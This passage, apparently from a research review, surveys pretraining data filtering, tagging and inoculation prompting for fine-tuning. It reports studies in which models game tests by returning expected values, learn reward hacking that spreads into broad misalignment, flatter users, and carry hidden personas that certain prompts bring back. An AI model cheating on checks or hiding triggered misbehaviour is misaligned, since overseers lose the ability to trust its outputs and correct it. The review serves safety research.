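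Gradient routing probably calls for a threshold that flags less text than the one used for filtering. The reserved weights absorb part of what the model learns from text the classifier misses. But harmless text flagged by mistake trains only those weights, so the model loses most of what it learned from that text when the developer deletes them. The developer can label doubtful text as uncertain so that it updates the whole network.

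When tagging, leaving doubtful text without a token would be risky, because the untagged text would then contain an unusually high share of borderline material. The model would learn to continue untagged prompts with similar material.

Of all the methods, suppression needs the threshold that flags the least text, because a false positive trains the model to be worse at something harmless. *DETER* uses two thresholds for this or a similar reason. Its filter removes 20% of the corpus's tokens, but it draws the text for suppression only from the highest-scoring documents, which make up 5%. *DETER* didn't vary the quality of the classifier, so it is unknown how much labelling errors harm suppression.

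### How errors show in the finished model

| Method | Sign of missed unwanted text | Sign of wrongly flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The model knows some parts of the forbidden subject well | The model is weaker on neighbouring subjects than an unfiltered twin |
| Tagging | Unwanted text appears after the good token | Harmless text appears after the bad token, and the model avoids some harmless topics after the good one |
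| Loss masking or deletion | The model can write particular forbidden phrases or facts | The model rarely uses certain harmless words, or uses them wrongly |
| Gradient routing | Some forbidden knowledge remains after the developer deletes the reserved weights | Deleting the reserved weights also damages harmless abilities |

The classifier that labelled the corpus will overlook the same kinds of text in the model's output, so a developer needs another way to find its misses. For example, people or a stronger model can check a random sample of unflagged documents before training. In the million-document example, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 53 unwanted documents. That is enough to estimate the miss rate and to notice whether many of the misses concern the same subject.

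## Whether a model must see harmful text to avoid producing it

Counting every harmful document a filter misses as an error assumes that the model would be better off without it. Some researchers dispute this for text such as hate speech. They argue that a model that has never seen such text can't recognise it, and so is harder to train to avoid it. If they are right, even a perfect filter could make a model harder to control.

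### The case for exposure

Jeff Wu made an early version of the argument in the essay *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021). Suppose a developer removes racist documents from the corpus, and a user then asks for an essay defending a racist claim. The model has still trained on many other essays and related statements, so it may generalise well enough to write this one. Wu preferred to keep the racist text, let pretraining teach the model what racism is, and then fine-tune the model to argue against it. Wu compared this to teaching a child about racism and how to combat it instead of sheltering the child from it, but called the analogy very imperfect.

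Wu accepted that fine-tuning takes more work, because someone has to write good examples and decide what the model should say. But Wu expected fine-tuning to become more effective and filtering less effective as models improved, because better models learn values from fewer examples and more easily infer the intent behind a racist essay.

The argument holds only if removing harmful text from the pretraining data makes a model worse at recognising such text, and if worse recognition makes the model harder to steer.

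### Toxicity filters and recognition

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured how filtering affects a model's ability to recognise toxic text. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on versions of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They scored each document from 0 to 1 with the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, and removed documents above various thresholds. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

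They then fine-tuned every model on the same labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and tested whether it could classify new ones. To measure toxic output, they used prompts that tend to provoke it. The table gives changes relative to the model trained on all of C4:

| Documents removed | Text kept | Recognition | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (score below 0.06) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
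| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Pretraining on a larger amount of toxic text improved recognition slightly. The strictest filter halved toxic output and reduced recognition by about a twentieth. Most of that reduction came from DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult examples, where accuracy in one round fell from 84.2% to 75.6%. Accuracy on the two other test sets fell by less than two percentage points.

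Part of the loss may be unrelated to toxicity, because the strictest filter discarded 39% of the corpus and the most toxic documents tended to be longer and better written than average. A filtered model can evidently learn to recognise most toxic text later from labelled examples. These tests didn't measure whether better recognition makes a model easier to steer.

### Adding toxic text, then steering

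Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested steering directly. They started from the idea that a network represents concepts as directions in its activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They defined the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

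Here v is a direction of length 1, so entanglement runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same line). Suppose the directions for toxicity and anger have an entanglement of 0.8. Pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity also pushes them 8 units away from anger, and the model may lose the ability to write an angry but harmless complaint. With an entanglement of 0.3, the same push moves them only 3 units away from anger.

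Li and colleagues trained a tiny model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. Rare features were more entangled with other features than common ones were, and they became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them. Li and colleagues reasoned that toxicity would be rare in clean text, so a model trained on that text would entangle it with other concepts.

They then trained versions of OLMo 1B on a fixed amount of C4 plus increasing amounts of 4chan text, up to 25%. They trained two models on each mixture, each on between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens. On average, linear probes on the attention heads were about one percentage point more accurate at recognising toxic text in the model with the most 4chan text than in the one with none. More heads also reached high accuracy, which matters because the steering method changes only a few of the most accurate heads.

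That method, inference-time intervention, shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model generates text. The researchers tested it on 3,000 prompts about demographic groups from Toxigen and 3,000 incomplete passages from Real Toxicity Prompts. They scored toxicity from 0 to 100 and used the loss on ordinary web text to measure how much the steering reduces general ability.

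| Treatment | No 4chan: Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss | 10% 4chan: Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

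Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, but every treatment made it less toxic than the clean model. The steered models became more toxic again as the share of 4chan text rose above 10%, though they remained less toxic than the clean model.

However, comparing the models at the same steering strength favours the one trained on 4chan, because strong steering raised its loss by 0.61 and the clean model's by only 0.28. A fairer comparison is between medium steering on the 4chan model and strong steering on the clean one, which leave the two models with almost the same loss. The 4chan model is much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3), so its advantage on the second test is doubtful, at least for strong steering.

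The larger rise in loss also fits poorly with the entanglement explanation, which predicts fewer side effects. (The same setting may shift the two models' activations by different amounts, so this isn't a decisive objection.)

The benefit of the 4chan text also varied between training methods. It was small with supervised fine-tuning, where the 10% model scored 37.6 on Toxigen and the clean model 39.3. It was much larger with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. With that method, the 10% model scored 27.5 on Toxigen against 38.9 for the clean model, and 13.0 against 29.7 on Real Toxicity Prompts. When attacked with optimised suffixes, the strongly steered 4chan model complied with 38.5% of harmful requests and the clean model with 46%, but the test used only 200 requests, so the difference could be chance.

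Li and colleagues also compared their approach with two earlier methods that label each training example's toxicity in plain text. These methods reduced toxicity to between 19 and 22 on Toxigen but left it at 28 to 30 on Real Toxicity Prompts. Weak steering of the 4chan model produced lower toxicity on both benchmarks, with a lower loss. A developer with access to the activations may therefore make better use of toxic text by steering than by adding a simple tag.

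### Learning about harm without the original text

Two experiments described earlier also suggest that some exposure to harmful text helps. In *Safety Pretraining*, training only on the safest text increased the attack success rate. Sam and colleagues found that, with ordinary sampling, their safe-only model was the least safe straight after pretraining. Models that began the safety interventions earlier also complied with more harmless requests.

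But the safer models in both experiments learned largely from rewritten passages and refusals. This supports teaching a model about harm, which a developer can do without keeping the original text.

A model can recognise a harmful request and still comply with it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes three code-writing models fine-tuned on harmful examples. Probes on the models' late layers could still separate harmful from harmless requests, with an AUC above 0.97. (The AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one.) The models complied with most harmful requests anyway. Exposure to harmful text can give a developer a starting point for training, but the model still has to learn to act on what it recognises.

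### Refusing a subject the model never learned

If a model must know a subject to refuse it, filtering medical text out of pretraining should make medical questions harder to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this with their largest models, which they had already trained to chat. They fine-tuned each model to refuse medical questions in one sentence and answer ordinary requests normally. They repeated this training with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

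The model trained with medical tokens deleted refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model generalised badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

In a variant of the experiment, the models learned to refuse with a special token instead of a sentence. Deletion again worked best, but the document-filtered model now refused few ordinary requests, so its earlier refusals of such requests came partly from the form of the refusal.

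Rathi and Radford used linear probes to separate medical tokens from other tokens. The probes did only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew. In models with 61 million weights, they also tested whether probes could separate text on neurology from text on infectious disease. Probes did substantially worse at this on models trained with either token-level filtering method than on unfiltered or document-filtered models.

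A developer who removes medical text from the pretraining data can train the model to refuse medical questions in general, but would struggle to make it answer questions about neurology while refusing those about infectious disease.

This kind of refusal probably rests on ignorance. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) distinguishes refusing because the model doesn't know the answer from refusing because the request is harmful. Models trained to refuse out of ignorance first, and to refuse harmful requests second, kept their general ability and still answered correctly, while the reverse order substantially reduced both. Training one kind of refusal evidently affects other behaviour too, so a developer can't assume that a model good at spotting unfamiliar questions will also spot harmful ones.

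### Familiar words and unfamiliar subjects

Rathi and Radford don't think their results contradict the research on toxicity. To refuse medical questions, the model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. An insult consists mostly of words the model has seen many times in other contexts, so the model has to recognise an unfamiliar use of familiar words, which is harder.

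Several results fit this explanation. Deletion, which hides medical words completely, led to better refusals than masking. The token-filtered models also had trouble telling two medical subfields apart, as expected if both were unfamiliar. The OLMo model trained without 4chan, a toxic forum, scored 41.4 on Toxigen, so it could still write toxic text.

O'Brien and colleagues draw a different distinction, between propensities, such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, and precise knowledge, such as scientific facts. They found that filtered models from *Safety Pretraining* didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones, and that prompts containing a few examples also overcame the filtering. Their own filter for biological knowledge had held up much better. They suspect that a model may need exposure to harm to control a propensity, because a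 propensity requires no precise knowledge. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, so filtering can keep them out.

These explanations differ when precise knowledge is expressed in everyday words. For example, a study might find that nervous ferry passengers pay 40% more when warned that only one seat is left. Filtering could keep the model from learning that figure. But a question about it would contain only familiar words, so the model might make up a number because it didn't recognise that it lacked the answer. Both explanations could be right, since the propensity explanation is about what a filter can remove and the familiarity explanation is about what the filtered model can recognise.

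Neither explanation has been tested cleanly, because the experiments differ in method as well as subject. Longpre and colleagues removed whole documents, Li and colleagues added text from a whole forum, and Rathi and Radford got their best refusals by deleting tokens. Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model was poor at limiting its refusals, even though medicine is supposed to be the easy case. The familiarity explanation can account for this, since medical phrases remained scattered through the other documents. But the disagreement over toxicity might also shrink if someone deleted toxic phrases token by token and then tried to steer the model.

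### Where different kinds of text fall

The evidence covers toxicity, compliance with harmful requests, and medical and biological knowledge. The table extends the familiarity explanation to other categories, which is partly guesswork:

| Flagged text | What makes it recognisable | Likely effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Insults and hate speech | A hostile use of mostly ordinary words | Less toxic output by default, but harder steering |
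| Scams and manipulative advice | The purpose of ordinary sentences | Harder steering, as with toxicity |
| Compliance with harmful requests | How one speaker responds to another | Little protection unless the model also learns to refuse |
| Clinical medicine, virology and nuclear physics | Specialist terms | Less knowledge, and easier refusal if the terms disappear everywhere |
| Malicious code | Mostly ordinary commands put to a harmful use | Mixed, depending on how specialised the technique is |
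| Personal details | A familiar format, such as a phone number | The model loses the particular details but still recognises the format |

Refusal matters less as a defence against attackers in specialist subjects, because a model that gives wrong answers, such as attributing botulism to cell division, is little help to them. Refusal still matters for ordinary users, who might believe those answers.

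The case for including toxic text in pretraining is strongest when the developer plans to steer the model afterwards and controls how people use it. Anyone with the weights can turn off inference-time steering, and without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean one. A developer who publishes the weights and relies on inference-time steering could therefore do more harm by adding toxic text than by filtering it out. Masking the loss on toxic sentences may be a useful compromise, as the Reddit experiment suggested.

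## Inoculation prompting: tagging during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data can also contain harmful examples, often combined with something the developer wants the model to learn. With inoculation prompting, the developer keeps these examples but adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, then omits it when people use the model. The instruction acts much like a tag, and researchers have studied closely what makes the behaviour return.

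### One training example

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, started with school mathematics problems. In one of them, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The researchers rewrote the worked answers in Spanish and in capital letters, so this one begins "NATALIA VENDIÓ". Suppose a developer wants the model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish. Filtering out the Spanish answers would leave nothing to train on. Inoculation prompting takes three steps:

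1. Put "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt of every example, leaving the question and answer as they are.
2. Fine-tune the model to predict the answers.
3. Remove that system prompt before anyone uses the model.

The researchers did this with Qwen2.5-7B, and also ran the reverse experiment, with a prompt asking for capitals. They then gave each model a neutral system prompt that told it to be helpful and concise:

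| System prompt in training | Answers in capitalised English | Answers in ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Asks for Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Asks for capitals | 0% | 96% |

The model in the first row learned both traits together, so it almost never showed one without the other. The other two models mostly showed only the trait that the prompt hadn't asked for. But this separation depended on the wording of the test. Without the request to be concise, the 75% figure fell to 35%.

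In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. GPT-4.1 normally learned to answer in Spanish about 60% of the time. When Tan and colleagues added the Spanish prompt to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French. This version is closest to tagging, because the developer has to know which examples to mark.

### Comparison with conditional training

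The inoculation prompt plays the role of the bad token in conditional training, and the developer likewise omits it at use time. The two methods differ in several ways:

| | Conditional training | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | A new token that means nothing at first | Words the model already understands |
| Starting point | An untrained network | A trained model, usually with settled habits |
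| Data | Billions of tokens on many subjects | Typically thousands of examples of one kind |
| Labels | One for every segment | None, if every example gets the same prompt |
| Normal use | The good token | An ordinary prompt |

The marker's existing meaning affects what the model learns. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on manipulative ferry advice, and the model gives "one seat is left" a probability of 2% under an ordinary prompt. The loss is 3.91, and the gradient on that continuation's score is proportional to 1 − 0.02, or 0.98. If adding "You pressure nervous customers" to the training prompt raises the probability to 60%, the loss falls to 0.51 and that factor falls to 0.40. The example then changes the model less because the line was already likely under the prompt. Tan and colleagues propose that this is why the method works.

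A strong enough prompt could reverse the update. If it raised the probability of the line to 90% when only 60% of the training answers contained it, training would lower that probability. In *Inoculation prompting*, an online discussion of the method, a researcher who had worked on the method similarly explains that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so fitting the data does not require strengthening the bad persona.

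### Which prompts work

Much of this research concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may also start giving dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause this: insecure code, cheating on set tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding the same system prompt during fine-tuning, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced the broad misalignment from all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, including writing insecure code, probably because the prompt described malice rather than bad programming.

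*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports results for three models with 6.9 billion weights each, two of which had pretraining data chosen to encourage good behaviour. A strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%, with no sign that the prompt and the chosen pretraining data interfered with each other.

The prompt has to fit the behaviour. In the insecure-code experiment, a prompt saying that the model's code often had subtle errors worked. A nearly identical prompt that didn't mention errors failed, as did a meaningless string. But a prompt's meaning doesn't fully explain whether it works. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on number sequences written by another model that had been told to love owls. This raised the share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. A training prompt about hating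 owls prevented the increase, while one about loving birds didn't, so the word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the sentiment.

A prompt can also get its meaning from earlier training. The researchers first taught a model to answer in German as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice", and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the same prompt gave no protection. In a second version, where Alice wrote in capitals, the prompt had a much weaker effect, so learned associations don't always work as well as plain instructions.

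### Cheating, flattery and abuse

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, independently developed the same method and tested whether models still learned the useful part of flawed data. They fine-tuned a base version of Qwen 2 on programming answers that all cheated by returning the value the visible test expected. The training prompts asked for code that would pass only that test. With two of the four prompts, the model solved more problems correctly than before training, although it had seen no genuine solutions. It presumably learned from the cheating answers how to follow instructions and write valid Python.

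The method also reduced abusive replies to Reddit posts and reliance on a false pattern in restaurant reviews. In a fourth task, models learned to agree with users about mathematics. The training prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

To help developers choose a prompt, Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate produced the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning. In four of five cases, this measure correlated with how well the prompt later protected the model, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the prompts made the base model cheat, so the selection method failed even though the prompts worked. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often fail to bring out harmful behaviour in the starting model, possibly because it refuses harmful requests.

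Training that reduces a bad behaviour doesn't necessarily teach a model the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* describes a version of the mathematics task rebuilt to stop models relying on shortcuts. On this version, inoculated models rarely both rejected the user's false claim and gave the correct answer.

### Use in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, so a coding model can discover cheating without seeing an example of it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that learning to cheat this way led to broad misalignment in a production training setup. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the broad misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude.

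The prompts in that work were fairly general, whereas Wichers and colleagues got their best results with prompts that described the exact form of cheating. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* argues that general prompts work well only when the model trains on its own answers. This matters because developers often can't predict how a model will cheat.

There is little outside evidence on the reinforcement-learning result. In 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce it with open models. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that these models cheated consistently but became broadly misaligned only in some runs. Average misalignment was highest in models trained with a prompt that asked for cheating, contrary to Anthropic's result. But the rates were low and the error bars wide, so Golechha and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

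### When the behaviour returns

A model can do well on standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tested it with other system prompts. The prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back substantial misalignment, but had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

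They also tested a dataset of 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 harmless answers that matched details of Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. When given that instruction, models trained without inoculation often said they were Hitler. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

| Model and system prompt, with the unusual formatting | Says it is Hitler | Misaligned answers to general questions |
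|---|---|---|
| Not inoculated, no system prompt | 31% | 11% |
| Inoculated, no system prompt | At most 1% in seven of ten runs | 6% |
| Inoculated, with the inoculation prompt | Nearly 100% | 13% |

(The second and third rows leave out one run in which inoculation failed, except that the "seven of ten" counts it.)

Restoring the inoculation prompt made the persona stronger than in a model that was never inoculated. Prompts with a different or even opposite meaning also brought the persona back, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters". "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect in some runs but brought out the persona at a rate of 90% in others. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, suppressing the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts restored it. A developer therefore can't assume that triggers found for one inoculation prompt will also work for another,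 or even for another run with the same prompt.

Dubiński and colleagues then tested two features of Anthropic's setup that might explain its success. One was on-policy data, meaning answers written by the model being trained. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using either its own wrong answers or another model's. With the exact inoculation prompt restored, 11.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned after on-policy training, compared with 21.6% after training on the other model's answers. Prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer triggered misalignment after on-policy training. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B.

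The other feature was reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer. Under the exact inoculation prompt, DeepSeek's misalignment was 18.4% after training on another model's ordinary answers. When the other model had written its answers with reasoning, misalignment was 6.3% if the researchers deleted the reasoning text before training and 3.1% if they kept it. The text itself therefore accounts only for the drop from 6.3% to 3.1%. The researchers think it works like a longer inoculation prompt, because in it the model explains that the user wants a wrong answer.

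### Predicting the triggers

Similar wording is a poor predictor of which prompts will bring a behaviour back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked instead at hidden states, the activations inside the model just before it starts to answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights on five kinds of bad advice, using the "malicious, evil assistant" inoculation prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

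For each of many system prompts, the researchers measured how closely the hidden state matched the average hidden state across the inoculated training examples. They compared this with the similarity of the prompt's text to the inoculation prompt, as scored by a separate language model. The table shows how well each measure ranked the prompts by how much of the behaviour they restored, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship:

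| Behaviour and model | Similarity of hidden states | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion weights | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion weights | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion weights | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion weights | 0.92 | −0.19 |

This helps explain how a harmless-looking prompt can trigger the behaviour, because the model may process it much as it processed the training prompt. A developer could use the measure to rank a long list of prompts and test the riskiest first, but would still need to think of the prompts. Kwon and colleagues found a correlation, but didn't test whether changing the hidden states changed the behaviour.

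### Reduced or gated

These results could mean that inoculation weakens the unwanted behaviour in general, or that it leaves the behaviour intact but ties it to certain prompts. Riché and Warncke call the second effect conditionalisation, and it follows the same logic as using a tag to gate flagged text.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, show that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can have this effect. If every training example begins with the same words, the model may show what it learned only after those words. This conditionalisation can suppress the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one. When they varied the prompt's wording during training, the wanted trait returned in ordinary use, but the unwanted trait also increased. They could not determine how much of inoculation's benefit comes from conditionalisation, and the share seems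 to vary greatly between experiments.

Conditionalisation can't be the whole explanation, because prompts that describe the trait work better than irrelevant ones. In the experiments with 6.9-billion-parameter models, some protection also remained when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. If the prompt had only made the behaviour conditional on its presence, restoring the prompt should have removed all the protection. Wichers and colleagues found no consistent pattern when they asked inoculated models to misbehave. Two of their six models complied more than models trained without inoculation, and the others complied equally or less.

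Both effects are probably real. For ordinary users, a fall in misaligned answers from 7% to 0.3% is a large improvement whatever its cause. But an average can hide the triggers. If 1% of prompts had the same effect as the inoculation prompt did on the smaller Qwen model, and the rest behaved like an empty system prompt, the overall rate would be

0.99 × 1.2% + 0.01 × 48.1% ≈ 1.7%

A developer testing a random sample of prompts would barely notice the difference from 1.2%, even though nearly half the answers to the triggering prompts would be misaligned.

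Clean examples, which show only the wanted trait, can weaken the triggers. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) repeated the 5% of training examples that were clean until these made up a quarter of the training data. They gave the clean examples varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait, and gave the other examples the inoculation prompt. Across six experiments, the resulting models showed less of the unwanted trait under unrelated prompts than models trained with ordinary inoculation, and kept more of the wanted one. They still showed the unwanted trait when a prompt explicitly asked for it.

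Mistakenly putting bad examples among the clean ones substantially increased unwanted behaviour, while mistakenly putting clean examples under the inoculation prompt made little difference. The equivalent for tagging is that giving a harmful page the good token is worse for behaviour than giving a harmless page the bad one.

### What carries over to pretraining tags

The most direct evidence about learned tags comes from *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, which adds a new token to the vocabulary and teaches the model its meaning before using it for inoculation. This teaching takes place in midtraining, a phase of next-token training between pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers trained a base model with 120 billion weights on 300 million tokens of documents about a "quarantine" mode, marked by the new token. In these documents, AI systems behave badly for research purposes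 when in the mode and behave well otherwise. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

| Model and system prompt at test time | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No midtraining, ordinary prompt | 49% | 41% |
| Midtrained, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Midtrained, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
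| Midtrained, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Midtrained, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

(The model in the first row had the same words in its fine-tuning prompts, but no special token and no documents explaining it.)

A token can evidently acquire enough meaning from ordinary documents to work as an inoculation prompt. But the English word "quarantine" removed all the protection against risky advice and most of the protection against broader misalignment, so deleting the token would not have been enough, as with the bad token in conditional training.

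Ordinary inoculation prompting protected better than the midtraining method against risky advice, and about as well against broader misalignment. The midtraining method was also hard to tune. It failed in a model with 30 billion weights and had mixed results in one with 550 billion. In a separate series of runs, increasing the midtraining documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens raised the rate of risky advice from 26% to 38%. The researchers suspect that with so many examples of bad behaviour, the model learned the behaviour better than the rule confining it to quarantine mode. Pretraining tags could have a similar problem, since a large corpus may contain many billions of tokens of flagged text.

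Even without tags, a model can learn to misbehave only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary conversations, without an inoculation prompt. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard tests. But when asked to format its answers as a Python string, a model trained with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. This fits the earlier calculation for untagged prompts, in which a suggestive prompt was enough to bring out flagged text.

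Two differences limit how far these results apply to pretraining. Tagged pretraining includes a lot of good text in varied contexts, which should help confine bad behaviour, as the repeated clean examples did. But an inoculation prompt works partly because the model can already produce the behaviour, so it has less to learn from each example. A new model can't yet do this, so the flagged text has to teach it both the behaviour and what the token means. Inoculation experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much knowledge a pretraining tag would keep out. Most of them test habits, such as flattery or writing in capitals, that the model could already produce before fine-tuning.

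## Testing what a trained model still knows

Measuring how much knowledge a tagged model holds requires three models that differ only in how the developer treated the flagged text: one trained on it without tags, one trained on it with tags, and one trained without it.

### Setting up the comparison

The models should match in size, settings and number of training tokens. The tagged model should train on a small random share of its corpus without tags. Otherwise, an untagged prompt will be unfamiliar and the model may do badly for that reason alone, as happened when Gao and colleagues tested a model without the web addresses it had always trained with.

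People or a stronger model should choose the test text, not the classifier that labelled the corpus. Each test also needs a control that applies the same tag to retain text. If the bad tag lowers scores by ten points on virology and nine on geography, it has mostly made the model worse at answering questions in general.

If tagging and filtering work as the theory suggests, the results should look like this:

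| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Tagged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default output | Some flagged text | Little flagged text | Little flagged text with the good tag |
| Loss on held-out forget text | Low | High | Lowest with the bad tag, higher with no tag, highest with the good tag |
| Questions about forget facts | Well above chance | Near chance | Well above chance with the bad tag, and probably with the others |
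| Relearning cost | Zero by definition | High | Close to zero with the bad tag |
| Questions with the answer in the prompt | High scores | High scores | High scores with any tag |

### How single tests mislead

Default output can't separate the filtered model from the tagged one, since both should behave well. Loss on forget text is more informative, but averaging it over a long passage can hide the effect of a tag. Suppose a share w of the good-tagged text is unwanted text that the classifier missed. An ideal tagged model then gives any unwanted passage at least w times the probability it would give that passage after the bad tag. For the passage as a whole, therefore,

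loss with the good tag ≤ loss with the bad tag − log w

In the earlier million-document example, w was 0.53%, so the good tag adds at most 5.2 to the total loss. Over 500 tokens that is about 0.01 per token, which is easy to miss. Most of the increase should fall on the opening tokens, before the text has made it clear that the tag is wrong, so a developer should report the loss on those tokens separately. (With perfect labels, w is zero and the formula sets no limit.)

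A high loss can also be superficial. *DETER* compared two ways of suppressing medical knowledge in a model with 113 million weights. One raised the loss on medical papers by 10.99 and the other by only 0.47, but the two models needed almost the same amount of fine-tuning to recover. Nearly all of the larger increase disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

Shilov and colleagues corrected for superficial losses by training a small adjustment to the model's output scores before measuring.

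Questions test facts more directly, though clues in multiple-choice options inflate the scores. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false biology, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on the real facts. They suspect the false documents made the models better at exploiting clues in the tests. Cloze questions and written answers reduce this problem but don't remove every clue.

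Low scores can also be misleading. A model trained on tagged text may have learned a fact but fail to state it after the bad tag because the flagged text contained few questions and answers. Putting a few solved examples on other subjects in the prompt would help to show whether the model hasn't learned the fact or is just unfamiliar with the format.

As a further control, testers can put the answer in the prompt. A filtered model should still be able to use it, so a correct response doesn't show that the model learned the fact in training. If the model fails, that would suggest it can't read the passage or follow the format, which would make its other low scores hard to interpret.

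### Measuring relearning cost

Relearning cost is usually a number of tokens:

relearning cost = the fewest forget-domain tokens of further training after which the model's loss on held-out forget text is no higher than the unfiltered model's

The relevant measure for a tagged model is the least further training it needs under any tag to match the unfiltered model, because anyone with the weights can choose the tag. If it matches the unfiltered model as soon as it receives the bad tag, that amount is zero, however much training it would need under the good tag.

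Further training can restore knowledge or teach it for the first time, and the amount of training needed doesn't by itself distinguish the two. One check is to train the model on unrelated text. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly lost its effect, while the filtered models' scores on the proxy questions didn't change. The articles were not about the target biology, so the circuit-broken models had evidently kept their knowledge of it.

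A second check is to train the model on half of the forget facts and test it on the other half. If the facts are independent, a model that recovers the untrained half must have learned it earlier. If the model improves only on the half it was trained on, it probably had no knowledge of either half beforehand. This check works even when the forget text also teaches the model the format of the test.

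### Published figures

The main experiments use different units, so only the figures within a row are directly comparable:

| Experiment | Unlearning after pretraining | Document filtering | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DETER*: medicine, 1.03 billion weights | 0.15 million tokens, after filtering | 0.10 million tokens | Token deletion 0.23 million, suppression 2.09 million |
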